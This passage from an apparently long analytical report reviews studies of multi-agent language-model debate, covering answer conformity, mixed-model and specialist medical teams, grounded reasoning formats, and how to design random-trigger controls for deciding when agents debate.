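Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' successes and failures. The group counts as three voters if the agents' errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) and as one if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). On questions where the agents had first disagreed, the three models' groups had between 1.02 and 1.07 effective voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with between 1.70 and 2.10 after twelve rounds of self-revision.

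When three agents began a debate split two to one and were unanimous after three rounds, they had settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. All three agents also ended up with the same wrong answer more often after debate than after self-revision, by 3.1 percentage points for Qwen, 7.4 for Llama and 3.6 for Gemma.

Accuracy hardly changed. Debate scored 1.2 points higher than a vote on the first answers for Qwen and Gemma, and 0.5 points higher for Llama, where the difference was not significant. The vote needed only three responses and the debates produced nine more, although Batra and colleagues describe the vote as using equal computation. Debate clearly outperformed self-revision only for Llama, because Llama's answers had become worse when it reconsidered them alone.

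Agreement can also make agents look more conformist than they are. Bertalanič and Fortuna report "modal sycophancy" of up to 85.5% in their main experiments, and describe it as agents abandoning their own reasoning for their peers' most common answer. But the measure counts every agent whose answer matches the most common one, including agents that held it from the start, so a team whose agents each solved every problem independently would score 100%. In their test of a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, the rate was 93.8% to 97.4%, although only 2.2% to 6.1% of its answers changed in any round.

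Comparing debate with self-revision gives a better idea of the effect of peers. On MMLU-Hard, an average of 81.7% of Qwen2.5-7B agents backed their team's most common answer after self-revision, compared with 90.1% after debate. Debate increased agreement, but agreement was also high without it.

Telling agents to resist their peers doesn't solve the problem, because sometimes the peers are right. Hao and colleagues told agents not to change an answer merely because others had chosen a different one. They tested this instruction on the fifth of cases in which a statistical model predicted that the agent was most likely to follow its peers. The instruction reduced changes from right to wrong answers by 1.4 points and changes from wrong to right answers by 2.1 points, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

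### Opinions that hardly move

Qian found much less change. Committees of two or three models debated 50 survey questions with no single correct answer, such as whether university matters more for boys than for girls. Some committees used only GPT-5.6 models, and others combined GPT-5.6 with the open models Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Members' final choices matched their first ones in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, depending on the committee.

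How often members said they agreed with each other depended far more on the prompt. When told to look for common ground, they reported strong agreement with a peer's message in 71% to 96% of replies. When told to attack every position, they reported this in only 10% to 19%. In a separate experiment, Qian secretly instructed one member to oppose whatever its partner had just said. The partner then changed its choice in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in normal debates, so heated disagreement in a transcript does not show that members are reconsidering their answers.

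A filler control showed that the arguments did have some effect. Qian asked the two open models to rate their own earlier statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree) after reading either a peer's argument or filler of about the same length. The filler was a sentence about a moderator noting the time, repeated to reach that length. In exchanges where both sides kept disagreeing, Qwen3.8-27B rated its statement 6.74 after the filler and 5.81 after the argument. Inkling's ratings were 6.97 and 6.84. Length alone can't explain Qwen's drop, so the model was responding to what its peer had written. Qwen usually kept its conclusion even when it agreed less with its earlier reasons.

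Members sometimes changed their choice when a peer raised something they had missed. Asked whether homosexuality is morally acceptable, one GPT-5.6 model first chose "not a moral issue", reasoning that an orientation is not an act. Inkling replied that people normally take the survey question to be about relationships and social acceptance, so the model's choice could look like an evasion. The GPT-5.6 model accepted the point and switched to "morally acceptable".

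### Why do the rates of change differ so much?

Half of the GPT-4o answers changed in Hao and colleagues' debates, but fewer than a tenth of the choices changed in Qian's committees. Much of this gap arises because Hao and colleagues reopened only the questions on which their agents disagreed. If the agents would have kept all their unanimous answers, the changes after full debate would amount to about 11% of all first answers, not far above Qian's figures. Qian's committees also had less to argue about, since their members strongly agreed with most of the messages they received, even when they weren't told to be friendly.

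GPT-4o's prompt also asked it to reconsider, while the committee members' prompt told them not to change their position "merely because you were asked to report it". GPT-4o saw only its earlier choice, whereas the committee members could reread their reasons. A model that can see a position it has already defended may simply stick to it. Qwen3.8-27B gave its original choice a probability of 45.9% when it saw only the question, and 93.0% when the discussion included its own answer.

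The task also matters. An agent that redoes a calculation can find a definite mistake, especially if its first attempt was rushed, but an agent that reconsiders a survey question rarely finds one. In all these experiments, every agent worked from the same question and the same facts. Qian suggests that agents would have more to learn from each other if they had different information or tools. The specialists in the knee system do have these differences, so the weak results for identical agents are only limited evidence against debates between specialists.

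The rates for GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters may not apply to current systems. Copies of newer models may disagree less often. Copies of GPT-4o disagreed on 1,048 of the 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions, and copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on only 141. But some newer models, such as Qwen3-Plus, are not more stable, and larger models may conform more. When Bertalanič and Fortuna tested a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters on GSM-Hard, an average of 96.5% of its agents backed the same answer after debate. Debate scored 58.6% and self-revision 63.0%.

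Their reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, did better. On 100 questions from MMLU-Hard, it scored 86% with a vote on its first answers, 87% after self-revision and 90% after debate. On GSM-Hard, it scored 73.0%, 73.6% and 72.0%. Debate's three-question lead over self-revision on MMLU-Hard could easily be chance, but models trained to reason at length may still benefit more from their peers' arguments than other models do. Qian's committees included the strongest models in any of these studies, but they answered survey questions, which have no right answers, so their results can't show whether debate makes such models more accurate than reconsidering alone.

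## Do specialist roles, different models or required message formats help?

Using different models gives a team more answers to choose from, but most of the benefit seems to come from pooling those answers rather than debating them. Role prompts alone have shown little clear benefit. A required message format can make agents' reasoning easier to compare, though accuracy did not improve in the main test of one. Giving agents different evidence may be the most promising option, but there is less experimental evidence about it than about the others.

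### Four ways to make agents different

Agents that share a model and a set of facts tend to share mistakes. Designers use the word "specialisation" for several remedies.

A role prompt tells an agent to act as, for example, a cardiologist. It may direct the agent's attention to findings it would miss with a general prompt, but it doesn't add knowledge to the underlying model. If the model's training didn't cover a rare disease, three "specialists" running on that model will probably all miss the disease.

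Different models are trained on different data, so they may fail on different questions. Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. At least one is right 70% of the time if they fail on the same questions, and always if they never fail on the same question. The team still needs a way to pick the correct answer when the models disagree.

Agents with different evidence or tools can correct each other more directly, because one may have a test result that rules out the other's conclusion. A required message format might expose mistakes by making each agent state the fact behind its conclusion so that another agent can check it, though the format itself adds no knowledge or evidence.

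### Specialist teams against a single model

Chen, Yi and colleagues reported a large gain for specialist teams in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Multi-Agent Conversation (MAC), their system, uses four doctor agents with different specialist knowledge or reasoning styles, and a fifth agent that supervises their discussion. *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis* reports that MAC's leading diagnosis was right in 34.1% of 302 rare-disease cases at the first consultation, compared with 19.7% for GPT-4 alone. The two setups differ in roles, number of attempts, discussion and supervision, so the gain can't be credited to specialist roles alone.

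*MedAgentBoard* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of medical agents with stronger single-model methods on 200 questions from each of several datasets. Most agents ran on DeepSeek-V3, with a separate model for images. MedAgents, ColaCare and MDAgents simulate consultations between clinicians, while ReConcile combines different models. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions from medical exams (MedQA), research abstracts (PubMedQA) and medical images (VQA-RAD).

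| Method | MedQA | PubMedQA | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, direct answer | 77.5% | 80.6% | 67.5% |
| One agent, step-by-step reasoning | 87.3% | 83.3% | 69.0% |
| Vote over step-by-step answers | 89.9% | 83.4% | 69.6% |
| MedAgents | 85.3% | 83.9% | 77.1% |
| ColaCare | 84.7% | 83.5% | 74.1% |
| MDAgents | 78.8% | 77.2% | 67.9% |
| ReConcile | 78.0% | 77.9% | 70.5% |

MedAgents scored almost eight points higher than a direct answer on MedQA. But a single agent that reasoned step by step did better than any of the teams, and voting over several such answers did better still. The best teams had a clearer advantage on the image questions, though a conventional model trained for such questions scored 89.1%.

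Zhu and colleagues also had agents predict from patients' hospital records which of them would die. They scored each method by how often it gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived. DeepSeek-V3 alone scored 76.9%, and the ColaCare team, running on the same model, scored 82.9%. GPT-4o alone reached 86.0%, and a conventional model trained on such records reached 94.3%. The single models made one prediction per patient, so averaging several predictions might have given DeepSeek-V3 the same gain as the team. These results support the knee system's design, in which conventional models calculate the risk and agents only interpret it.

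Teams did best on data-analysis tasks. On 12 tasks of building a prediction model from COVID-19 records, the OpenManus framework solved five, while the single model solved one and produced no result on six. However, OpenManus could run its code and see the results, while the single model only wrote code. Access to tools is a more likely explanation for the gap than discussion between agents.

### Do different models correct each other?

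Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) made an influential case for mixing models in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*. They tested five debate methods with four models on nine sets of questions. No method significantly beat a single step-by-step answer in more than a fifth of the 36 combinations of model and question set. They suspected that agents running on the same model had too little to teach each other, so they had the program pick either GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B at random each time an agent had to write something.

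| Debate method | GPT-4o-mini only | Llama only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues' method | 74.3% | 69.9% | 76.7% |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4% | 66.5% | 75.7% |
| ChatEval | 74.8% | 69.6% | 75.1% |
| AgentVerse | 75.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |

Zhang, Cui and colleagues report improvements of 2.7% to 8.2%, but they compare each mixed team with the average of the two single-model teams. Compared with the better of those teams, mixing gained at most 2.4 points and lost 1.7 points with AgentVerse. A user who knows which model is better could also ask that model alone. GPT-4o-mini's step-by-step scores average 77.0% over the same nine sets, slightly above the best mixed debate. On the seven sets where voting was possible, a vote among GPT-4o-mini's own samples averaged 80.4%, compared with 80.0% for the best mixed debate.

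Later tests mostly had similar results. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that mixed teams usually scored somewhere between the worst and the best single-model teams. Ferreira and colleagues ran 230 mixed teams and compared their debates with a vote over nine independent answers from the same models in the same proportions. The vote was slightly more accurate than debate and cheaper to run, and it clearly beat the best single model. The different small models therefore made up for each other's mistakes without needing to debate. Accuracy also depended heavily on the members' ability, ranging from 75.6% for teams of weak models to 93.7% for teams of strong ones.

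The effect of mixing models can be hard to predict. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates, a team of five Qwen and five Llama agents scored 33.7% on GSM-Hard, lower than either single-model team. But a team of Llama and Ministral agents scored 62.0%, far above either single-model team. In six of eight comparisons, the mixed team did worse than the better single-model team.

Debate can also reduce the variety that mixing models is meant to provide. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), agents from five model families worked on creative tasks. In one comparison, debate scored higher than voting on quality (85.6 versus 79.2) but lower on diversity (3.29 versus 3.41).

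Mixed teams look better in medical diagnosis. *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reused the MAC system but removed the specialist roles, so the doctor agents differed only in their models. The mixed team was o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with another copy of o4-mini as supervisor. On rare-disease cases, its leading diagnosis was right 39.3% of the time, compared with 37.6% for Gemini alone and 36.6% for three Gemini doctors. Its list of ten possible diagnoses included the right one in 61.4% of cases, compared with 57.1% for the best single-model team. The list may matter more to a clinician who wants to know what else to consider.

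The evidence is weaker on 165 published case reports. The mixed team's leading diagnosis was right in 36.4% of cases and the three o4-mini doctors' in 35.8%, a difference of one case.

The supervisor complicates these comparisons further, because it writes the final list. The "single-vendor" Gemini team used models from two vendors, with o4-mini supervising three Gemini doctors. On the case reports, this team was right 33.9% of the time, compared with 20.0% for Gemini alone. But o4-mini alone scored 32.1%, so the supervisor could account for most of that rise.

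Yuan and colleagues tested other supervisors on 40 of the rare-disease cases. Three o4-mini doctors scored 15.0% with o4-mini as supervisor and 32.5% with Gemini. The mixed team beat the best single-model team by 5 to 15 percentage points, or two to six cases, depending on the supervisor. It led with every supervisor, which is some evidence for mixing models. None of the tests merged the three models' lists without a conversation, so they don't show whether the doctors needed to talk.

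### Which features of a debate matter in a logic puzzle?

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) varied six features of a debate, including the team's size and make-up. The agents read statements by the characters in a puzzle and had to work out whether each character was a knight (who always tells the truth), a knave (who always lies) or a spy (who may do either).

Three agents first label all the characters independently. They then discuss one character at a time, and after each discussion every agent gives a complete new solution. A vote on each character settles the final answer, with GPT-5 breaking ties. The table shows how often the whole solution was right.

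| Characters in the puzzle | Vote before debate | Vote after | Average agent before | Average agent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.3% | 69.3% | 35.3% | 77.1% |
| 6 | 6.0% | 46.7% | 27.1% | 55.6% |
| 8 | 3.3% | 36.0% | 22.7% | 44.9% |

These gains are far larger than those on exam questions, but the agents also got many more chances to solve each puzzle. In a puzzle with eight characters, each agent revises its solution at least eight times. Without a self-revision control, we can't tell how much the other agents' arguments contributed.

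The vote also did worse than the average agent, both before and after debate. The standard team combined a strong, a medium and a weak model, so the two weaker models may often have outvoted the strong one. Wu and colleagues conclude that the strongest member's ability limits the team. If so, the most useful comparison would be with the strongest model working alone for as long as the whole team.

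They used a regression on 745 debates to estimate how each feature affected the share of characters that the team labelled correctly:

- If a team labelled 10 points more characters correctly at the start, it finished about 6 points higher.
- A fourth agent added 6.6 points. This agent was always the strongest model available, so the gain may reflect its ability rather than the size of the team.
- Teams without a clear majority at the start finished 8.5 points higher than others with the same initial accuracy.
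- Each extra character in the puzzle cost 3 points.
- A second full pass through the characters, a different order of discussion and letting agents see each other's confidence had no significant effect.

A group of three different strong models did modestly better than three copies of GPT-5-nano, though the other two models may simply have been better at the puzzles.

The results also show a drawback to adding a weak model for variety, since it adds a vote to whatever the majority believes and rarely corrects it. When most of the team was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash still ended up with the right label 34.4% of the time and GPT-5-mini 30.0%, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time in the standard team.

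### Making agents give their grounds

Agents can agree on an answer for incompatible reasons, and a vote would record only the agreement. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives the example of three agents that all recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat. The first correctly explains that atropine blocks the receptors that slow the heart. The second claims that it stimulates the heart as adrenaline does, and the third claims that it stops the body breaking down acetylcholine.

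To measure this problem, Wang and Yang take the agents that gave the majority answer and split their explanations into steps. They compare every step in one explanation with every step in another:

score = −1 if a language model detects a contradiction, and otherwise the similarity in meaning of the two steps

Each step's score is that of its best match in the other explanation, and the overall alignment is the average of these scores. The contradiction rate is the share of steps whose best match is still a contradiction, so as the formula is written, a step counts only if it contradicts everything in the other explanation. The rate could therefore miss a disagreement about how atropine works if both agents also wrote that it speeds up the heart.

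They also designed the Grounded Debate Protocol. Every step of an agent's reasoning must contain a claim and its ground, which is a named medical fact, mechanism or guideline. In the debate round, agents must also agree with, disagree with or extend a specific claim by another agent, and if they disagree, they must give a ground of their own. Agents are also prompted not to change their answer simply because others disagree.

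Three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B answered 500 questions from MedQA and 499 from MedThink-Bench, a set with more answer options per question.

| Procedure | Questions | Similarity of reasoning | Contradiction rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent vote | MedQA | 0.801 | 10.8% | 83.8% |
| Ordinary debate | MedQA | 0.787 | 3.5% | 84.2% |
| Grounded debate | MedQA | 0.912 | 9.8% | 81.4% |
| Independent vote | MedThink-Bench | 0.801 | 16.1% | 41.5% |
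| Ordinary debate | MedThink-Bench | 0.769 | 5.4% | 41.5% |
| Grounded debate | MedThink-Bench | 0.914 | 12.7% | 39.1% |

After an ordinary debate, agents contradicted each other less, but their reasoning was less similar. Wang and Yang call this combination the consistency illusion. The new protocol made the reasoning much more similar without improving accuracy. It scored 2.4 points below independent voting on both sets, but the difference was not significant.

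The figures for ordinary debate need some caution. On 15.2% of the MedQA questions, no two agents gave the same answer after the debate, compared with 0.4% before it. If those questions counted as wrong, the debaters must have got 421 of the other 424 right to reach 84.2%. More likely, those questions were left out of the accuracy figure or scored in some other way. If they were left out, debate did considerably worse than the vote over the full set. The debate prompt also ended by asking only for an answer, so agents may have written shorter explanations, with fewer points to match or contradict.

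Part of the gain in similarity probably comes from wording. The required format raised similarity from 0.801 to about 0.835 before the agents had read anything from each other. An agent that takes a stance on a colleague's claim will also tend to repeat the claim, which makes their explanations look alike even if the agent hasn't checked it. Most of the effect remained when Wang and Yang removed the labels "claim", "ground" and "stance" from the text, but the repeated content was still there. Three medically trained raters also judged 50 pairs of explanations, and their ratings correlated only weakly with the automatic score (0.26).

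Making agents reason more alike isn't always better, either. The paper treats "complementary reasoning", in which agents reach the same answer by different but compatible routes, as a severe failure. Among the 50 correct answers with the least aligned reasoning on MedQA, it found 23 such cases after ordinary debate and none after grounded debate. But the agents' agreement on a diagnosis is less convincing when they no longer reach it by independent routes. On MedThink-Bench, independent agents covered 88.8% of the points that experts considered important, compared with 85.6% after grounded debate and 80.2% after ordinary debate.

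The format may be more useful to a person reviewing the debate than to the agents. A reviewer can look up a named mechanism or guideline more easily than a vague explanation. In the same kind of sample, cases in which agents relied on conflicting facts rose from 2 to 12 on MedQA and from 1 to 15 on MedThink-Bench. Wang and Yang think the format revealed conflicts that free text had hidden. It would take a separate test to find out whether the format helps reviewers catch more wrong answers.

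### Different information or different wording?

Specialised tools can be valuable without debate. *AI agents in clinical practice* describes DeepRare, a system that extracts a patient's symptoms, ranks genetic variants and consults guidelines and genomic databases. It reached 70.6% accuracy across 3,604 patients. Its components contribute different information as steps in a single process, with no debate between them.

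Comparisons between a specialist team and one agent rarely isolate the effect of that information. *A Multidisciplinary Team–Based Large Language Model Framework for Predicting Postoperative Neurological Complications*, for instance, compares a team of surgeon, anaesthetist, neurologist and supervisor agents with the surgeon agent alone, so the team also gets more attempts.

An experiment on the knee system could separate the effects of information and wording. It would use one model throughout and give the agents either separate parts of the patient's data or all of it, with either specialist or identical general instructions. Any benefit from separate data under identical instructions would come from information, and any benefit from specialist instructions when both agents had all the data would come from wording. The experiment would also need a single agent with all the data and as many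 attempts as the team, because dividing the evidence can hide connections. For example, an agent that sees only the scans can't notice that a finding fits an unusual symptom.

The studies of medical teams described here don't make that comparison. Yuan and colleagues vary the models while keeping the instructions fixed. Wang and Yang vary only the format, using the same model throughout. Every agent in both experiments sees the same case. The hidden-story debates show that an agent can help a judge by supplying evidence the judge lacks, but not that two specialists reason better when each has only part of the evidence. In the knee system, the evidence is only partly divided, since the Physiologist also reads the Structuralist's summary.

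## What does a control without the trigger measure?

A control without the trigger measures whether the trigger sends the right cases to debate. In the most useful version, the system debates the same number of cases but picks them at random. If the trigger gives better results than random selection, the cases it selects benefit more from debate than the cases it leaves out. The comparison doesn't show why they benefit. The agents may be gaining from a second look at a difficult case rather than from each other's arguments.

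### What the trigger adds over chance

Let B be the change in a case's score if the system debates it. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0, B is +1 when debate corrects a wrong answer (a repair), −1 when it spoils a right one (a break), and 0 otherwise. Let T be 1 if the trigger fires and 0 if it doesn't, let q be the trigger rate, and let E[ ] be the average over all cases. Compared with never debating, triggered debate changes the average score by E[TB], because cases that skip the debate keep their score.

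A rate-matched random trigger gives every case the same chance q of a debate, so it gains qE[B]. The difference between the two is the covariance of T and B, which is positive when the trigger tends to fire on cases with a higher B:

E[TB] − qE[B] = Cov(T, B) = q(1 − q)(E[B | T = 1] − E[B | T = 0])

The last bracket is the average benefit of debating a flagged case minus the average benefit of debating an unflagged one. The trigger therefore beats chance only if debate helps flagged cases more, on average, than unflagged ones.

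Suppose a system has 100 cases and its trigger flags 20 for debate. In the flagged cases, debate would correct 6 wrong answers and make 1 right answer wrong. In the other 80, it would correct 4 wrong answers and make 6 right answers wrong.

| Policy | Cases debated | Repairs | Breaks | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never debate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Real trigger | 20 | 6 | 1 | +5 |
| Random trigger at the same rate (average) | 20 | 2 | 1.4 | +0.6 |
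| Debate every case | 100 | 10 | 7 | +3 |

Here, debating the 20 flagged cases yields on average 4.4 more right answers than debating 20 cases chosen at random. A random 20 would include, on average, only 4 of the flagged cases and 16 unflagged ones. Debating the 16 flagged cases left out would have gained 4 right answers, while debating their replacements loses 0.4. The factor q(1 − q) in the formula is the share of cases swapped, 16 in 100.

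The share is largest when the trigger fires on half the cases. With the same difference in benefit, a trigger that fired on 2% of cases would beat chance by about half a right answer per hundred cases. In a small study, a trigger that rarely fires can therefore look no better than chance, even if it picks cases well. The trigger rate in the knee study is unknown, so it is unclear how large a difference its control could have revealed.

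Statisticians use the same comparison to evaluate rules that decide which patients receive a treatment. *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning* (Li and Imai, 2024) derives the covariance formula for this comparison. *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules* (Imai and Li, 2019) explains why the random rule has to treat the same proportion of people as the rule being tested. Suppose debating all 100 cases would gain 10 right answers. One trigger fires on 80 cases and gains 7, and another fires on 20 and gains 5. Debating 80 random cases would gain 8 on average, so the first trigger does worse than chance even though it gains more in total than the second. Debating 20 random cases would gain 2 on average, so the second trigger does better than chance.

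A trigger can also beat random selection in a system that would do better without any debate. If debate makes more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, a good trigger may do better only because it avoids the most harmful debates. Suppose debate loses 1 right answer among the 20 flagged cases and 16 among the other 80. Triggered debate then loses 1, while random debate at the same rate loses 3.4 on average. Imai and Li note that when a treatment does harm on average, the best random rule is to treat no one. A study of a trigger therefore also needs a condition without debate.

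### The same design in a brain-stimulation trial

Doctors can reduce the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by stimulating the brain through an implanted electrode, normally without pause. In *Adaptive deep brain stimulation in advanced Parkinson disease*, Little, Pogosyan and colleagues (2013) tested a system that switched the current on only when the electrode detected strong activity in a frequency band linked to movement problems. Each of their eight patients also tried no stimulation, continuous stimulation and random bursts. The four conditions correspond, in order, to triggered debate, no debate, debate on every case, and debate started at random as often as the real trigger would start it.

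The current was on for 44.3% of the time with the real trigger and 43.3% with random bursts. Compared with no stimulation, specialists who watched videos without knowing the condition rated patients' movement 49.7% better with triggered stimulation, 30.5% better with continuous stimulation and 6.7% better with random bursts. Without the random condition, Little and colleagues could not have ruled out that switching the current on and off helped regardless of timing.

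Assessors who knew the condition put the improvement from random bursts at 33.7%. Some of that difference may come from examining patients in person rather than on video, but it is large enough to show why raters shouldn't know the condition. This also applies to clinicians rating reports, and those in the knee study did not know which system had written each report.

The arithmetic is simpler for debate in one respect, because debating one patient's case normally doesn't affect the next patient's case, whereas stimulating a brain at one moment can affect it later. The covariance formula assumes there is no such effect between cases. It would fail for agents that remember earlier debates, because the choice of which cases to debate would then affect later answers.

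### Different ways to take the trigger away

Ahadian and colleagues say the trigger signal in their control is "removed or randomized" but don't specify which, and the two could give different results.

A control without the trigger signal still needs a rule for starting debates. One option is to debate every case, but that changes the number of debates as well as the choice of cases. In the example, the real trigger gets 2 more right answers than debating everything, because debating the other 80 cases would lose 2 right answers. This comparison can help someone decide whether to install a trigger, but it doesn't show whether the trigger chooses cases better than chance.

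In the knee system, conflicts between the specialists would still start debates if only the score threshold were removed. Those conflicts depend partly on the score, so the supposed control would still depend on it.

Another option is to shuffle the signal by giving each patient's score to a different patient. The same number of scores pass the usual threshold, so the trigger rate doesn't change. But the shuffled scores must go only to the trigger. If the agents received another patient's score of −4 for a knee whose pain matched the model's prediction, they might conclude that the patient had far less pain than expected. The control would then do worse partly because it misled the agents.

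A labelling error produced a version of this control in a memory experiment. *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects* (Ezzyat, Kragel and colleagues, 2023) reports on 47 epilepsy patients who studied lists of words. A program trained on each patient's brain recordings stimulated the brain when it predicted a memory lapse. For 13 patients, the error had scrambled the link between the recordings and the words they remembered, so their programs could not learn when to stimulate.

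Stimulation raised recall by 10.4% (p = .01) with the properly trained programs, while recall fell by 3.4% (p = .60) with the scrambled ones. A direct comparison of the two groups gave p = .08, so the evidence that timing made the difference is suggestive but not conclusive. A study of triggered debate should likewise compare the real and random triggers directly, not just test each against no debate.

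A designer can also ignore the signal and start debates at random. The right probability is harder to set if a discussion can trigger more than one intervention. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (Arman, 2026) studied groups of five agents discussing a false claim. When the agents' messages became too similar, a monitor instructed every agent to find a flaw in the consensus. In the control, each turn had a 14% chance of leading to the same instruction.

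With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor intervened 1.19 times per discussion and the random control 1.02 times. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 0.90 and 1.22, so the control intervened about a third more often. A discussion ended once the group accepted the correction, so unsuccessful groups had more turns in which an intervention could occur. When each case can have only one debate, a designer can keep the numbers equal by drawing exactly as many cases for the control as the real trigger flagged.

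Psychologists have a related method called a yoked control, in which one participant receives whatever help a partner's behaviour has triggered. *Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement* (Faber, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2024) used it with 62 medical students playing an emergency-care game. The game adjusted its help to one student in each pair and gave the other the same help. The two groups did equally well, but the help happened to suit the second student's needs in 64.9% of scenarios.

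Faber and colleagues had paired students with similar experience, which probably made such matches more common. Copying trigger decisions between similar patients would cause the same problem, since the "random" debates would tend to fall on the cases that needed them. Shuffling across all patients avoids this, though some will still overlap by chance. In the example with 20 flagged cases, the real and random triggers give the same decision on 68 of the 100 cases on average, so only the other 32 can show a difference between them.

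### When the agents also read the signal

In the knee system, the discordance score both starts the debate and serves as evidence in it. A control that withholds the score altogether changes both which cases the agents debate and what evidence they have, so either change could explain a worse result.

Ahadian and colleagues write that all their configurations received the same score, which suggests that the agents in the control could still read it. But they present the control as a test of whether the gains come from "meaningful discordance-aware reasoning" rather than extra dialogue. If agents in both conditions knew the score, comparing the conditions can't show whether knowing it helped. If the control hid or scrambled the score for all its agents, the comparison can't separate the benefit of knowing the score from the benefit of the trigger.

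A two-by-two design separates these effects by varying how debates start and whether the agents can see the score. The figures below are invented and show the net gain in right answers per 100 cases, compared with agents that have the same information but do not debate.

| Start of debate | Agents see the score | Agents do not see the score |
|---|---|---|
| Real trigger | +5.0 | +3.0 |
| Random trigger at the same rate | +0.6 | +0.4 |

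Compared with picking cases at random, the real trigger adds 4.4 right answers when the agents can see the score and 2.6 when they can't. Showing the agents the score adds 2.0 to the gain when the real trigger picks the cases, but only 0.2 when they are picked at random. A researcher who compared only the full system with a control that lacked both features would find a difference of 4.6 and could easily credit all of it to the trigger. In this example the score is most useful in the cases it flags, so the 4.6 can't be divided neatly between timing and information.

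The score is also hard to hide. An agent that knows the reported and expected pain can calculate the score by subtracting one from the other, so the designer must also withhold the expected pain. Agents may also infer from the start of a debate that the score was large, unless they know that debates can start at random. Hiding the score would also change the reports on cases that never go to debate, because the Physiologist normally uses the score in its first report, so the design needs a separate no-debate condition for each column.

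### Running every case both ways

If the signal affects only whether a debate starts, researchers can compare the policies in one experiment. They save the specialists' first reports, then finish every case once without debate and once with it, which gives an estimate of B for each case. To find the result of a real trigger, they take the debated version of the flagged cases and the undebated version of the rest. They can use the same two versions to find the results for any other threshold, for a random trigger at any rate, and for debate on every case.

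With both versions of every case, researchers can also remove the luck of a particular random draw by calculating the average over all possible draws. In the example, random debate gains 0.6 right answers on average, but single draws of 20 cases vary with a standard deviation of about 1.7, so one draw could easily lose an answer or gain two. Researchers can also calculate how often a random draw would match the real trigger. Fewer than 1% of the possible draws would gain 5 or more right answers, which is fairly good evidence that this trigger does better than chance.

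The method requires 100 debates, compared with 40 for one run of the real trigger and one of the random control. But it can save clinicians work, because they would read two reports per patient, or 200 in all, and could use those ratings to compare any number of policies. The agents' answers vary from run to run, so researchers should ideally repeat both versions. They should also choose the threshold on different cases from the ones they use to test it, or they may pick one that works only by luck.

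Li and Imai solve a harder version of this problem, because doctors usually can't both treat and not treat the same patient. They show that one experiment that assigns treatment at random can evaluate any number of treatment rules afterwards. If running every debate cost too much, researchers could similarly run debates on a random half of the cases and estimate each trigger's result from the cases where its decision matched the random assignment. Li and Imai find that, under some simplifying assumptions, this method gives a more precise estimate than an experiment that assigns treatment by the rule for half the people and at random for the other half.

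None of this works if the agents also cite the score and the researchers want to know what would happen without it. Hiding the score changes B itself, so they would have to rerun both versions with the score hidden.

### Whether the argument caused the gain

Both the real trigger and the random one start genuine debates, so comparing them can't show whether the agents needed to argue. Suppose B is the sum of two effects:

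B = S + A

S is the change when agents reconsider alone, and A is the further change when they also exchange arguments. The advantage of the trigger then divides in the same way:

Cov(T, B) = Cov(T, S) + Cov(T, A)

Suppose that, in the example, self-revision alone would gain 4 right answers among the flagged cases and lose 2 among the others, and that exchanging arguments would add 1 more among the flagged cases and none elsewhere. Then 3.6 of the trigger's 4.4-answer advantage would come from choosing cases that benefit from a second look, and only 0.8 from choosing cases that benefit from argument. This is a realistic worry, since self-revision has often done about as well as debate on exam questions.

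Debate can improve answers even when the real trigger does no better than a random one. Suppose debate adds 2 right answers among the 20 flagged cases and 8 among the other 80. Both groups gain one right answer per ten cases, so debating 20 cases chosen at random would also add 2 on average. The trigger doesn't pick out cases where debate helps more, but debating all 100 cases would add 10 right answers.

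To test whether the argument itself improves answers, researchers have to keep the trigger and replace the debate with self-revision or filler. If debate still does better than both, the content of the messages is probably helping.

| Comparison | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered debate and no debate | Does adding triggered debate improve the results? | Whether the choice of cases, the extra steps or the argument is responsible |
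| Real trigger and random trigger at the same rate, with the same information | Does the trigger pick cases that benefit more from debate? | Whether they benefit from argument or from a second look |
| Triggered debate and debate on every case | Does skipping the unflagged cases improve or worsen the results? | Whether the trigger chooses better than chance |
| Signal visible and signal hidden, with the same cases debated | Does knowing the signal help the agents? | Whether the signal is a good trigger |
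| Triggered debate and triggered self-revision | Do other agents' messages add anything to a second look? | Whether the content of the messages matters or only the extra text |
| Triggered debate and triggered revision after filler | Does the content of the messages matter? | Whether the agents need to reply to each other or only to share information |
| Triggered debate and independent answers using the same computation | Is debate a good use of the computation? | Which part of the debate is responsible for any gain |

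Ahadian and colleagues tested a team that never debated, so their study compares debate with no debate. They also tested a control without the trigger, but it isolates the effect of choosing when to debate only if it started debates as often as the real trigger and gave the agents the same score. They did not include a self-revision or filler control, so even a clear advantage over the trigger-free control would not show that the specialists' arguments improved the reports.

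## What happened when debate ran without its trigger?

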